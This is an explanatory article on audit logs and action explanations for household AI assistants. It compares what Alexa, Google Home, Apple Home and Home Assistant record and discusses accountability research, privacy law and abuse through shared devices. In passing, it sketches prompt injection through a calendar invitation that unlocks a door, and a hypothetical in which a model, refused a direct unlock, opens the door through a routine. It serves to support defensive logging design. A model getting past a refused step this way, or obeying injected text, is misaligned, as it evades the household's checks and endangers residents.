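# Audit trails and action explanations for household AI assistants

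## What a household AI assistant does and what traces it leaves

A household AI assistant is software, usually built around a language model, that controls devices in a home in response to speech, text or routines, or on its own initiative. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini for Home, and Assist, which is part of Home Assistant, an open-source program that people run on their own computers. These assistants turn lamps and heating on and off, lock and unlock doors, search camera footage and start routines. Because they act on physical things and often have to guess what a resident meant, residents may want to know afterwards what the assistant did and what led to it.

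Users can check an audit log, a time-ordered record of what the assistant and the devices did, kept for later examination. The linked entries that lead from an action back to its cause form an audit trail. Users can also ask for an explanation, which tells a person why the assistant acted or failed to act. An explanation can name the wrong cause even when it sounds right.

### The front door at 02:14

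Suppose the assistant unlocks the front door at 02:14. Any of several inputs that these products accept could have caused this. A resident may have come home late and asked for it. A routine may have started, such as one that unlocks the door when a certain phone comes near. The speaker in the living room may have picked up a line from a film. Or someone outside the household may have sent a calendar invitation containing the words "unlock the front door", and the model mistook them for an instruction while reading the next day's appointments.

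The lock does the same thing in all four cases. Whatever tells them apart lies further up the chain.

### From the microphone to the bolt

The speaker first checks the sound in the room for a wake word. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, an Echo device neither stores audio nor sends it to the cloud until it detects that word or someone presses a button. Amazon's servers then check for the word again and cut the stream if they do not find it. These checks can fail. A voice on television saying "Alexa" may set off what Amazon calls a false wake, and the clip goes into the account's history like any other. Newer modes drop the wake word for part of the conversation. Alexa's Follow Up Mode, which Amazon turns on when a customer joins Alexa+, sometimes treats a remark to another person in the room as a request. Google's release notes for Google Home (2026) describe a similar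 mode, which also works for guests, that leaves the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer.

Speech recognition comes next, usually on servers run by the assistant's maker or a supplier. It leaves a transcript of the words the system recognized, correctly or not. What is kept after this step depends on the provider. Amazon saves recordings and transcripts for the customer to review. Home Assistant's paid cloud service is testing a speech engine from Soniox, and *2026.9* (Frenck, 2026), the project's September release notes, repeats the guarantee that nobody logs, stores or trains on the audio. A typed request skips both steps and leaves only its own text.

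The language model receives much other information along with the transcript. Amazon lists notes, calendars, emails, attachments and linked accounts among the things Alexa uses to fulfil requests. Some commands never reach the model. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a simpler built-in agent that handles plain commands and passes the recent exchange on to the model, so that "Add rice" makes sense after "Add milk to my shopping list". The trace that matters at this step is the complete text given to the model, because only there would the calendar entry appear next to whatever else the model was working on.

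The model controls devices only through tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software, such as "unlock front door". The program around the model, called the harness, carries out each call and usually writes the log. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, defines an action *a* as a device, a service of that device and the arguments for it. The action turns the present state of the home into the next one: *H*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*H*ₜ, *a*). Before applying an action, the simulator checks that the operation exists for that device and that the arguments are within the permitted range. It doesn't check why the call was made, so "unlock" is valid for a front-door lock no matter who wanted it opened.

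The command then travels through a hub in the house, through the lock maker's cloud, or both, and the lock reports its new state back. The maker of a device may also keep its own usage data. Some locks have an internal access log as well, and Frenck lists a new connection to one Italian make that copies this log into Home Assistant. A television controlled by infrared cannot report its state because the signal travels only one way, so Home Assistant records an assumed state, as Frenck (2026) explains in *2026.4*. The entry shows the command the software sent, which the television may not have carried out.

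Applied to the front door, the traces would differ as follows.

| Trace | Resident's command | Routine | Television | Calendar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | Resident's voice | None | Film dialogue | None, or an unrelated question |
| Transcript | The request | None | Much the same words | None, or the unrelated question |
| Text given to the model | The request | None, if the rule runs without a model | Much the same words | The calendar entry |
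| Command to the lock | Unlock | Unlock | Unlock | Unlock |
| State of the lock | Unlocked, 02:14 | Unlocked, 02:14 | Unlocked, 02:14 | Unlocked, 02:14 |

The records in the two bottom rows are the easiest to keep, but they don't show the cause. The audio shows whether the resident or the television spoke, but it requires recording inside the home. The calendar case is the hardest to explain because, without a record of the model's input, a reader would find only an unlocked door and perhaps a harmless question about tomorrow's appointments.

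### Written rules and interpreted requests

A fixed routine's actions are much easier to explain than a model's. Home Assistant's *Testing automations* describes the trace, or record, that the program makes each time an automation (its word for a routine) runs. The trace shows which trigger started the run, whether each condition passed, what each action did and which variables changed. It also preserves the automation's configuration at that moment, which matters if somebody edits the automation later. A reader can compare the configuration with the rest of the trace and see that it produced the recorded actions.

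One test sentence in *SMH-Bench* is "the dining room feels like a steamer". No such rule connects it to an air conditioner setting, so the model has to choose a remedy or ask what the speaker wants. *SMH-Bench* tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks and counted a control task as a success only if the right devices ended in the right state and the others stayed as they were. The best performer overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 94% of single explicit commands and 92% of ambiguous requests in its stronger test setting. In the other setting it succeeded on 73% of ambiguous requests, so the way the test presents the home to the model makes a large difference. The homes were simulated, and newer models may do better.

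The same model did worse at setting up automations to run later, succeeding in 64% and 71% of cases in the two settings. Once a model has written a routine, every run appears in the log as the execution of a fixed rule, with a clear trigger and result, even if the model misread the request when it wrote the routine days earlier. The trace of the run would lead back to the rule but not to the misreading.

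Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* (May 2026) describes routines that start when a camera shows an event the resident has described in ordinary language. The action is fixed in advance, but a model judges from the pictures whether the event has happened. Google's *Gemini for Home*, written for developers, explains that the camera selects key frames and supplies data about them, and that Google's cloud stores these with the video for uses such as written descriptions. Anyone checking why such a routine started would need the frames as well as the rule. Past errors give some reason to want those frames. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025) collected complaints from early users whose summaries included people who were not there and misidentified animals. Those complaints are a year old,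 and Google announced more accurate descriptions in April 2026.

Household assistants sometimes act without being asked. Alexa's Hunches feature uses device states, earlier interactions and signals such as location, and it can turn off the lights when it infers that everyone has left. Amazon enables some of these automatic actions by default.

### What the main products keep and show

The makers' own help pages support the following summary.

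| Product | What happened | Who asked | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Yes, in a device history | Indirectly, through the voice recording | Only what the system took the words to be |
| Google Home | Yes, some devices by subscription only | Indirectly, through a separate history of voice requests | No general account of causes |
| Apple Home | Yes, for locks and certain other devices | Not among the stated contents | Not among the stated contents |
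| Home Assistant | Yes | Yes, for changes a person makes in the app | Yes for routines, in part for the model |

Alexa keeps two histories. Review Alexa History plays back recordings and shows transcripts, typed requests and Alexa's responses. Amazon recommends it for finding out whether Alexa misunderstood a word. Smart Home Device History covers the status and use of connected devices, and can include changes that people made by hand. It goes back 30 days in the app, and older data is available on request. To investigate the front door, a resident would find the unlocking in the device history and then search the voice history for a clip from about 02:14. If the clip contained film dialogue, it would be easy to recognise. If there is no clip, the cause could still be a routine, a hunch or the calendar. The account holder, the person who set up the system and controls its settings, can delete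 the recordings and transcripts that help show who wanted an action, while Amazon may still retain records of the action itself.

Google likewise spreads these records over several places. According to Google, the Activity tab of its Home app gathers camera events, network faults and suggestions, but shows lights, appliances and media devices from other makers only to Google Home Premium subscribers. Owners of the Nest x Yale lock can view its history in the app. Voice requests are saved to a Home History in the user's Google account if that setting and voice recognition of the speaker are both on, and are kept for 18 months by default, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

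The Home Brief, which appears in the Activity tab every evening, is a model's summary of what the cameras recorded that day. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, it is available only to adult administrators of the home on the Advanced plan. If a resident turns the feature off for one camera, the summary leaves out that camera's events. A brief might mention a person at the door in the early hours, but it is a poor place to look for the command that opened the door.

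Apple's *View smart home accessory activity in the Home app* says the app's Activity history keeps up to 30 days of events from locks, garage doors, alarm systems, contact sensors and some thermostats, end-to-end encrypted so that Apple cannot read them. Camera recordings are separate. Apple also warns that Activity "cannot guarantee that events are captured in all circumstances" and that events can be lost in a network or power failure, so an empty list for the night is weak evidence that the door stayed locked. Any resident with permission to edit accessories can turn Activity off, which deletes the whole history.

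Home Assistant shows the most about what caused an action. Since September 2026, clicking any entry in its Activity panel opens the chain of events behind it: the person, schedule, state change or other event that started it, any automations or scripts in between, and the final change, with times to the millisecond. Before that, Frenck writes, users had to guess which automation was responsible and work backwards. According to Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations*, an entry may instead show "No cause was recorded for this activity", often because someone pressed a button on the device or used its manufacturer's app.

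The detailed traces also disappear quickly. By default, Home Assistant keeps traces of only the last five runs of each automation, including runs that stop at their first condition. A routine that runs often could therefore displace the trace from 02:14 before morning. A power failure at 02:20 would also erase the traces recorded since the last restart. Activity entries have a separate retention setting, and not all of them are automatic observations. Home Assistant's *Log activity* shows how a routine can add an entry with any wording its author chooses.

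Since April 2026, the program has offered another view for actions that a language model chose. Basic Tutorials, a technology site, describes a "Show Details" area beside each of the assistant's answers that shows the model's reasoning steps, its tool calls and their results. A resident could use it to see that the model read a calendar before making an unlock call. It is harder to tell whether the displayed reasoning actually produced the call.

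### Where opinions divide

People who agree that the 02:14 unlocking needs an explanation still disagree about how much to record. A user in the Home Assistant forum thread *Activity logs becoming more and more useless* had excluded automations from the database to save space. Months later, the user found that the log showed a helper switch as the trigger but omitted the automation behind it. Fuller records, however, can expose private information. Home Assistant warns that a downloaded trace can contain passwords and a person's location.

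A second dispute is whether explanations can replace logs. Most residents would rather hear one sentence than read a list of timestamps, and Alexa already answers some spoken questions about its own actions. But the model's explanation is reliable only to the extent that it is based on what happened.

Vendors also differ in who may read the record. Apple lets residents but not guests see it, while Google limits its camera summaries to adult administrators. The entry that explains the unlocked door may also reveal to the account holder when a teenager or a lodger came home.

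The last question is who should write the log. In all four products, the company or project that supplies the assistant or the home-control software also supplies the main log. If that software mistakenly treated a calendar entry as a command, the household would have to rely on the same software for evidence of the error, unless the lock or another party's system kept a separate record.

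## The case for recording enough to reconstruct every action

The argument for full records starts from the fact that nobody can go back and record what the system missed. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work for individuals, says that once an agent has acted for people, they should be able to know what happened, prove it to third parties, and verify that the agent stayed within its authorized limits. A notification that the front door opened at 02:14 is not enough for any of these.

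Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state this view most precisely in *Auditable Agents*. They call a system accountable if someone can determine whether it followed the rules and who or what was responsible. They claim that no agent system can be accountable unless it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to settle both questions. They write about AI agents in general, and their running example is an office assistant that emails out customer information it should have kept private. The reasoning also applies to a home, because locking a door is a tool call, just as sending an email is.

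### Five conditions, applied to the front door

An audit should end in a verdict with five parts, *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), each of which depends on one condition. The parts are the action *s*, the context *c* in which it happened, the finding *ν* of whether it complied with a stated rule, the responsible party or chain of parties *r*, and the guarantee *σ* that protects the record from alteration.

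Action recoverability gives the value of *s*. Nian and colleagues measure it by coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the average share of necessary fields recorded for those logged actions. Suppose the assistant read a calendar and then unlocked the door, but the log records only the unlocking, with two of the four necessary fields. Coverage and fidelity are then both one half. A log that lists every call by name but omits the details can have full coverage and almost no fidelity.

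A complete log entry can still mislead if the steps around it are missing. Suppose the harness refused the assistant's first attempt to unlock the door because nobody had confirmed it, and the model then started a "Welcome home" routine that unlocks the same door without asking for confirmation. A log that shows only the routine looks like a record of an ordinary homecoming. The lifecycle coverage condition prevents this by requiring the log to show every phase of a run, including refusals, retries, approvals and handovers to other software.

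Policy checkability means that a program could decide from the log alone whether a rule was kept. Nian and colleagues limit this to what they call structural policies, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. A household example is "No unlocking between 23:00 and 06:00 without a resident's confirmation." They leave rules that aren't structural, such as "Don't let in anyone we wouldn't want here," as an open problem.

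To establish who is responsible for an action, the log has to trace it from whatever carried it out back to whoever set it off. In the calendar case, the chain runs from the lock to the routine, the model, the invitation and finally the outsider who sent it. If the log stops at the account holder's name, investigators may hold the account holder responsible for something that happened while they were asleep.

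The last condition is evidence integrity, because the others help little if someone can change the entry without detection. The paper grades integrity in four levels: no protection, append-only storage, linked entries, and digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

The paper argues that each of the five conditions can fail while the other four hold, and that privacy limits how a system may collect evidence but isn't a sixth condition. It offers no formal proof that five are enough, and it allows that agents with physical effects may need another. In a home, one possible addition is that the record must match the actual state of the room, which a system can't guarantee when it only assumes a device's state, as with the infrared television.

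### What one missing field does

Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* concerns rules that a program can check. Let π be such a rule, *F*(π) the set of fields needed to decide it, and *L* the audit log. If some field in *F*(π) is missing from every entry relevant to the rule, then π(*L*) = ⊥, meaning that one cannot tell from the log whether the system complied. This follows because deciding the rule requires each field in *F*(π) to appear in at least one relevant entry.

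For the rule about unlocking at night, *F*(π) contains the action, the device, the time and the confirmation. The log could contain any of these entries:

| Entry in the log | Finding |
|---|---|
| Unlock, front door, 02:14, confirmation: resident, by phone, 02:13 | Complied |
| Unlock, front door, 02:14, confirmation: none | Violated |
| Unlock, front door, 02:14 | Undecidable |

The entry in the bottom row would look the same whether a resident had tapped "yes" on a phone or been asleep. Adding the lock's history and a month of thermostat readings would not help, because neither contains a confirmation. The confirmation can be in a separate record, such as one kept by the phone app, as long as the two records share an identifier that lets a reader match them.

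Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but went unrecorded, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For the front door, the harness should therefore write "confirmation: none", as in the middle row, and never leave a blank.

Taken literally, the proposition is stricter than it needs to be. If the door opened only at 15:00 one day, the proposition would make the rule undecidable for that day, even though the rule clearly was not broken. Requiring the confirmation field only for unlockings at night fixes this and does not change the result for 02:14.

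A more serious difficulty is that the proposition doesn't fully support this view. It shows that a log must hold the fields needed to check its rules, and a household with three rules might need very few. The case for recording enough to reconstruct every action also depends on the premise that nobody can list all the questions in advance. The calendar case gives this premise some support. Few households would have thought of a rule against unlocking doors based on text from outsiders, and checking that rule afterwards requires a field recording where each piece of text the model read came from. If the harness didn't save that field that night, later analysis cannot recover it.

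Nian and colleagues tested how much an auditor can recover without logs. Their method hides statistical signals in the text that each of several cooperating models writes, so that an auditor can later work out which model wrote which part. With all identifiers removed, it attributed between 21% and 25% of the material to the right model, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. A household could expect to recover even less, because a command to a lock contains no prose that could carry such a signal.

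### A log entry for the unlocking

No single source gives a complete list of fields for a household assistant, so the entry below combines several proposals for AI agents in general. Its values come from the calendar case in which the first attempt was refused.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 | When did this happen, and what came just before? |
| Requester, and how identified | Resident A, matched by voice | Who spoke, and how does the system know? |
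| Input and its source | "What's on tomorrow?", bedroom speaker | What did that person ask for? |
| Model and software version | Model, harness and standing instructions, each with a version number | Would the assistant do the same today? |
| Context given to the model | The question, the device list and tomorrow's calendar, with the sender of each invitation | What else could have prompted the action? |
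| Tool call with arguments | Run routine "Welcome home", which unlocks the front door | What exactly did the assistant order? |
| Permission check | Routine allowed, lock not checked separately | Which rule let it through? |
| Confirmation | None | Did a resident agree? |
| Device response | Lock reported "unlocked" at 02:14:09 | Did the command take effect? |
| Refused or retried attempts | Direct unlock refused at 02:14:05, no confirmation | Did the assistant try something else first? |
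| Link to the causing entry | Calendar read at 02:14:03 | Where does the trail lead next? |

The core of the list comes from Nian and colleagues, who describe each step of a run by its type, input, output, time and context, where context includes approvals and the chain of callers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, and to give end users an interface for inspecting what the agent did for them. It also calls for logging the model's reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The table leaves reasoning out because a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, whereas the harness can observe everything else on the list directly.

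The permission and link fields follow *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Its sample record, designed for agents that pass tasks to one another, contains the caller's verified identity, the authorization used, an outcome of "completed", "failed" or "rejected", an error code, and the parent task's identifier. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes writing an entry before and after an action, and another if the action fails. If the power went out after the assistant sent a command to a lock but before the lock replied, the log would still show the attempt.

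The record also needs version numbers, which are easy to overlook. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of an imagined bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, with which prompt templates and settings, and who approved them. The paper recommends that organizations track versions of prompts and tool descriptions, as well as of the model itself. The problem is worse in a household, because the supplier can change a cloud model overnight without anyone in the house changing a setting. A resident who repeats a question the next day and gets a harmless answer learns little about the first answer unless the versions match.

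An action's log entry may need to link to a cause recorded much earlier. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found an add-on that instructed the agent to edit a memory file which influences its later behaviour. If an assistant saves "open the door when the courier comes" to such a file in May and acts on it in October, the October entry should link to the May entry that recorded the instruction being saved. That link would show that the model had read the text before it acted, but wouldn't prove that the text was the reason.

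### Whose voice the log names

It can be hard to record who requested an action. In a Home Assistant forum thread, *Attributing actions to the voice-invoking user in Logbook*, one user writes that he and his wife have both trained Google Assistant to recognize their voices. The log shows the right name when either of them changes something through their own login, but it shows his name whenever either of them uses Google Assistant. He presumes this is because he set up the connection. Changes made with a physical button appear without a name.

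This is one undated report, and the products may have changed since, but it shows how the error arises. Google's software could tell the two voices apart, but Home Assistant apparently received only the account used for the command, and it recorded the account's owner as the person responsible. If the wife had unlocked the door by voice at 02:14, the log would have named her husband. A false name is more harmful than a blank because a reader has no reason to doubt it.

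The user suggests that Google could pass on which voice it recognized, or that Home Assistant could write "by voice command" and leave out the name. The second option would be less informative but at least true. That is why the entry above records how the system identified the requester along with the name. "Resident A, matched by voice" and "Resident A, owner of the linked account" are very different evidence of who made the request.

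Passing on the speaker's identity would require two organizations to agree on what they share. For this reason, *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) argues for recording how data flows into, within and beyond each system, though it concedes that no technical measure will solve accountability by itself. Research on AI agents hasn't solved the problem either. The logging tool that Nian and colleagues tested records what carried out a call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain behind the call.

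### Earlier systems that traced causes

Researchers built logs that record causes in smart homes well before language models ran those homes. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) begins with a device log in which a motion sensor fires and the front door unlocks at 11:13, and a light comes on at 11:14. Either event could have switched on the light, and the log doesn't show which did.

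Their system, ProvThings, rewrites the source code of home-automation apps before they run. It marks security-sensitive data, such as a lock's state, and sensitive commands, such as the one to unlock it, then adds recording instructions only to the code paths that connect them. The records form a graph linking each command to the events and data that led to it. A user can search the graph backwards to find out why the door opened, or forwards to see what else the same event set off. *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (2024), a literature review, calls these "why" and "what" provenance. At 02:14 a resident would want both, because an invitation that opened the door might also have switched off the alarm.

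In one worked example, a malicious app was supposed to lock the front door when everyone left. It fetched the word "unlock" from an attacker's website when the owner installed it, then used it weeks later to unlock the door while the house was empty. The graph linked the unlocking through a timer to the website. A log of that day's device events would have shown that the door was unlocked, but not why.

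Wang and colleagues tested ProvThings on Samsung's SmartThings platform with apps they had written to carry out 26 known kinds of attack, including unwanted unlocking. Two of the authors drew the correct graph for each attack by reading its code, and ProvThings reproduced all 26 in full. The result is strong but narrow, because the team wrote the test apps themselves, had access to the source code, and assumed that the devices sent accurate reports. They had not yet tested whether ordinary users could understand the graphs. The method also depends on readable paths that a language model lacks. An analyst can see which variable in an ordinary app reaches the unlock command, but any part of a language model's input may affect any part of its output.

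The assumption that devices report real events can fail in a home. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) describes an attacker who places equipment just outside a house and fakes a motion signal, which puts the house into "home" mode and turns on a light. A causal log would correctly trace the light to the motion event but would not show that the signal was fake.

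Babun, Sikder and colleagues (2018), in *IoTDots*, tried to cover this gap by comparing devices with one another. Their system also inserts logging instructions into SmartThings apps, but then trains a Markov chain, a statistical model of how the combined state of all the devices normally changes from one moment to the next. A light that stays off while the motion sensor beside it fires is suspicious. They tested it in an office, not a home, with 22 devices and 10 users over seven days, and collected 84,209 records.

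The system was about 98% accurate at recognizing three activities that could happen at any time, such as someone moving a sensor or changing the thermostat from outside. It was 93.9% accurate at recognizing someone entering at an unusual hour, the nearest match to 02:14, with a false positive rate of 12.9%. Accuracy for the two activities tied to particular hours fell as low as 86% as more people used the office. The system detected tampering almost perfectly when two devices were affected but did much worse when more than ten were. These results are inferences about what probably happened, so they are more useful for deciding which nights to look at than as evidence about one particular night.

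*Transparent and Tamper-Proof Event Ordering in the Internet of Things Platforms* (2022) tested whether a gateway in the home could distinguish between simultaneous chains of events. With ten other chains running, the gateway returned the correct graph for a smoke alarm, a window and a sprinkler every time, in about 3.5 seconds on average. Although that would be slow for approving a command, it is fast enough for answering a resident's questions in the morning.

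### The cost in time and storage

One objection is that this much recording would slow the assistant and fill its disk. On speed, Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call over 1,000 consecutive calls. They measured it on Aegis, a program they built to run between a model's decision to call a tool and the software that carries out the call. The delay includes extracting the text of the call, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying it, and comparing it with the rules. One call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The model itself typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a resident wouldn't notice the added delay. The paper presents the figure as the delay from checking and recording together, but the steps it lists don't include writing the signed record. Nobody has repeated the measurement on a home hub.

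Aegis also blocks calls. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues argue that even a household with a good blocker needs a detailed log, with an explanation for each blocked action and a trace of each allowed one. The "Welcome home" case supports them. The check on the direct unlock command worked but the door opened anyway, and the owner would need a record of both attempts to see which gap to close.

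The older systems were slower but still usable. In a simulator, ProvThings added 20.6% to the time 236 apps took to handle an event, and in two tests with physical devices it added about 5%. IoTDots at first delayed an app by 2.4 seconds for every record it sent. Babun and colleagues cut this delay to about 30 milliseconds by sending records in batches and not waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues found that 168,000 events took up 89 megabytes with their causes recorded and 29 megabytes in SmartThings' ordinary log. They estimated that a very active user generates 500 events a day, which take up 260 kilobytes with causes included. Recording the causes therefore adds about 180 kilobytes a day. An assistant driven by a language model would need more storage, mainly for the text given to the model. In the estimate below, the top row comes from their figures and the other rows are deliberately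 generous assumptions.

| Kept each day | Quantity | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Device events with causes | 500 at about 530 bytes | 260 KB |
| Entries for the assistant's actions | 100 at 2 KB | 200 KB |
| Text given to the model | 100 at 40 KB | 4 MB |
| Recorded speech, uncompressed | 100 clips of 5 seconds | 16 MB |

This comes to 600 entries and about 20 megabytes a day, or 7.5 gigabytes a year, which fits on a small memory card. Without the speech, it is 4.5 megabytes a day, or 1.6 gigabytes a year. Ten times as many device events would add less than 3 megabytes a day. Much of the text given to the model, such as the list of devices, is the same every time, so the harness could store it once and refer to it. Camera pictures would add perhaps a few hundred kilobytes each, and continuous video would take far more space than everything else.

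So neither speed nor disk space is a good reason to leave out the confirmation or the calendar text. But nearly all of those 20 megabytes would be what people said in their own home and what the assistant read on their behalf, and keeping that raises a privacy objection however little space it takes.

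## The case for recording little and letting the household delete it

A log reveals a lot about the people in a home even if it contains no speech. Suppose the bedroom light went off at 23:40, the front door opened at 02:14, the hall light came on a minute later, and the heating in the spare room went up at 02:20. A reader would guess that a guest arrived in the night. After a month of entries, the reader would know when the residents usually sleep, leave and return. Transcripts would also show what they asked for, and could include parts of their arguments if the assistant was activated by mistake.

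The main reason for recording little is that nobody can leak, steal or search a record that doesn't exist. Rules about who may open the log protect people less, because the account holder usually sets them. The account holder can see when everyone else came home, and the others may not know that a history exists. This gives one resident power over the rest, even if they only wanted the assistant for better lighting. On this view, an assistant should record no more than a task needs, delete records soon, and let the household delete whatever remains at any time.

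### Two principles in European law

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts this view into law. Its data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. Its storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The article doesn't set a number of days. A recording used only to carry out a spoken command has served its purpose within seconds, but the same recording might be necessary for weeks if the purpose is to let residents find out why their door opened.

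The GDPR permits an audit log, but the supplier has to say what the log is for and delete entries once they no longer serve that purpose. This is a problem for the argument for full records, which assumes that nobody can list in advance all the questions people will have. A purpose as broad as "someone may want it one day" would hardly limit what the supplier keeps.

The regulation also doesn't apply to what a person does as part of a purely personal or household activity, although it does apply to companies that supply the means. Amazon must therefore follow Article 5 for the recordings on its servers, but a husband who scrolls through the door history to see when his wife came home probably falls outside the regulation. She would then have to rely on other law, such as a statute against stalking. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption in the 2014 *Ryneš* case, which concerned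 a home camera that also filmed the public street, but that ruling protects passers-by more than the people indoors.

If a family runs Home Assistant on its own computer without any cloud service, the log stays at home and no company holds it, so Article 5 may not bind anyone.

### The Alexa case

American law similarly lets a company keep the data of a child under 13 only for as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, accused Amazon of breaking this rule. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), which the Justice Department filed on 31 May, alleges that Alexa by default kept recordings and transcripts of adults and children indefinitely. More than 800,000 children had their own profiles. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first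 formally demanded information, Amazon began to offer automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but it left indefinite storage as the default.

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to answer their requests, to let parents review old recordings, and to improve speech recognition. The FTC replied that answering a request requires keeping the recording for only a few seconds, and that the other two purposes don't require keeping it forever. The second reason is close to the case for an audit log. The agency accepted that parents may want to review recordings and objected only to the unlimited period, so the complaint gives no guidance on whether 30 days or 18 months would be right.

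The allegations about deletion matter just as much for this view. Until mid-2019, when a customer deleted a recording, Amazon removed the audio but kept a transcript for its own use. The play button and the text disappeared from the customer's screen, which suggested that the audio and transcript were both gone. Amazon discovered in February 2018 that it was also failing to delete some location data on request, and it was still finding such failures in early 2022. Customers could not check any of this. A household that asks a cloud service to delete its data has to trust the supplier to delete every copy.

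Amazon settled for $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the court entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) on 19 July. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must delete voice and location data on request and must delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. The FTC's proposed order also bars Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve products, but exempts products made before the deletion. The order requires Amazon to delete adults' recordings only when the customer asks.

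### The end of local processing on Echo speakers

Some Echo owners could once keep their devices from sending voice recordings to Amazon. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025) quotes the email in which Amazon told customers that the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting would end on 28 March 2025. Amazon explained that Alexa's new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud. The change directly affected few people because, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, the setting existed on only three Echo models and only for US customers who used them in English.

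According to Amazon's current FAQ, a recording of each spoken request goes to the cloud, including some requests that don't need the cloud. Certain Echo devices can still control lights, plugs and switches during an internet outage, but Amazon says they send the recording once the connection returns. This upload seems unnecessary for switching on a lamp, since the device has already carried out the request.

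Customers can still tell Amazon not to save recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio after processing the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation. It also deletes the household's voice IDs, the acoustic models Alexa uses to recognise each speaker. A household that chooses this setting, the most private available, therefore loses the main way for its log to show who spoke.

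### What a thin record loses at 02:14

If the living-room speaker unlocks the front door because a character in a film spoke the command, what the residents can find out the next morning depends on which records they kept.

| What remains | Can they tell the television from a resident? | Can they tell whether anyone spoke? |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, transcript and action | Usually, by listening | Yes |
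| Transcript and action | No, because the words are much the same | Yes |
| Action only | No | No |

If only the record of the action remains, a parent may suspect a teenager who was asleep but has no way to prove it. Selective deletion can also mislead. A resident who let someone in could delete the clip but leave the unlocking in the device history, where it would look like a fault.

Those who favour keeping few records can answer that it is better to prevent an unwanted unlocking than to log it in more detail. Amazon already lets customers require a spoken code for purchases. A similar code for the door, unknown to the film's characters, would have kept it locked without anyone having to record the living room. A code works less well against a routine that unlocks the door without asking for it, and after such a failure the household would still need a record to find the gap.

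### Abuse through shared devices

Ordinary privacy research can easily miss the danger from other people in the home. The people interviewed for *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) worried about governments, hackers and companies, but none of them raised this danger. According to the paper, this result is not representative, because the interviews did not focus on threats within the home and people at risk there are less likely to volunteer for such studies.

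Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, reached victims of partner violence through eight organisations in the American Midwest and Northeast that support them. They interviewed three survivors and 17 advocates, who support survivors and know many cases, and collected 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. Five of the 20 participants described abusers who used activity logs or notifications to follow a partner's movements. Abusers could tell when the partner came and went from an alarm being disarmed, a garage door opening or a motion-sensor light. In another case, the abuser learned from a smart speaker when the partner would be at the grocery store and confronted them there.

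The same interviews also give reasons to keep logs. One abuser harassed a partner by changing the temperature through a smart thermostat. The survivor was sure who was doing it but could not prove it, and an advocate complained that such devices don't usually show which user made a change. Another survivor suspected that a partner was watching through the video doorbell. The doorbell logged live viewing, but the partner could delete the entry before the survivor got home.

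That doorbell shows a problem with letting "the household" delete its records, because one member may have something to hide. Stephenson and colleagues cite Geeng and Roesner's finding that the person who installs the devices has the most control over them and may deliberately restrict the others. If that person is abusive, letting the household delete records mainly protects them.

Survivors of intimate partner violence may also need deletion. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) argues that tools for survivors should help them gather evidence and also hide their contact with support services. Someone who asks the kitchen speaker for a shelter's number needs that request deleted before the account holder opens the voice history. The same person may need a record of the partner's thermostat changes kept for months, so a single retention period for the whole log cannot meet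 both needs.

Better logs would help abuse survivors in court only where the obstacle is a lack of evidence. For *Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin*, Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who help survivors with legal proceedings, including advocates, attorneys, a judge and a police officer. Account logs or statements came up as evidence in nine of the 12 sessions, and participants said that logs from a platform or phone company add weight to screenshots. But they had not seen evidence of abuse through smart-home devices in any proceeding. The paper gives two possible reasons, that the evidence may be lacking or that the abuse may not fit Wisconsin's statutes.

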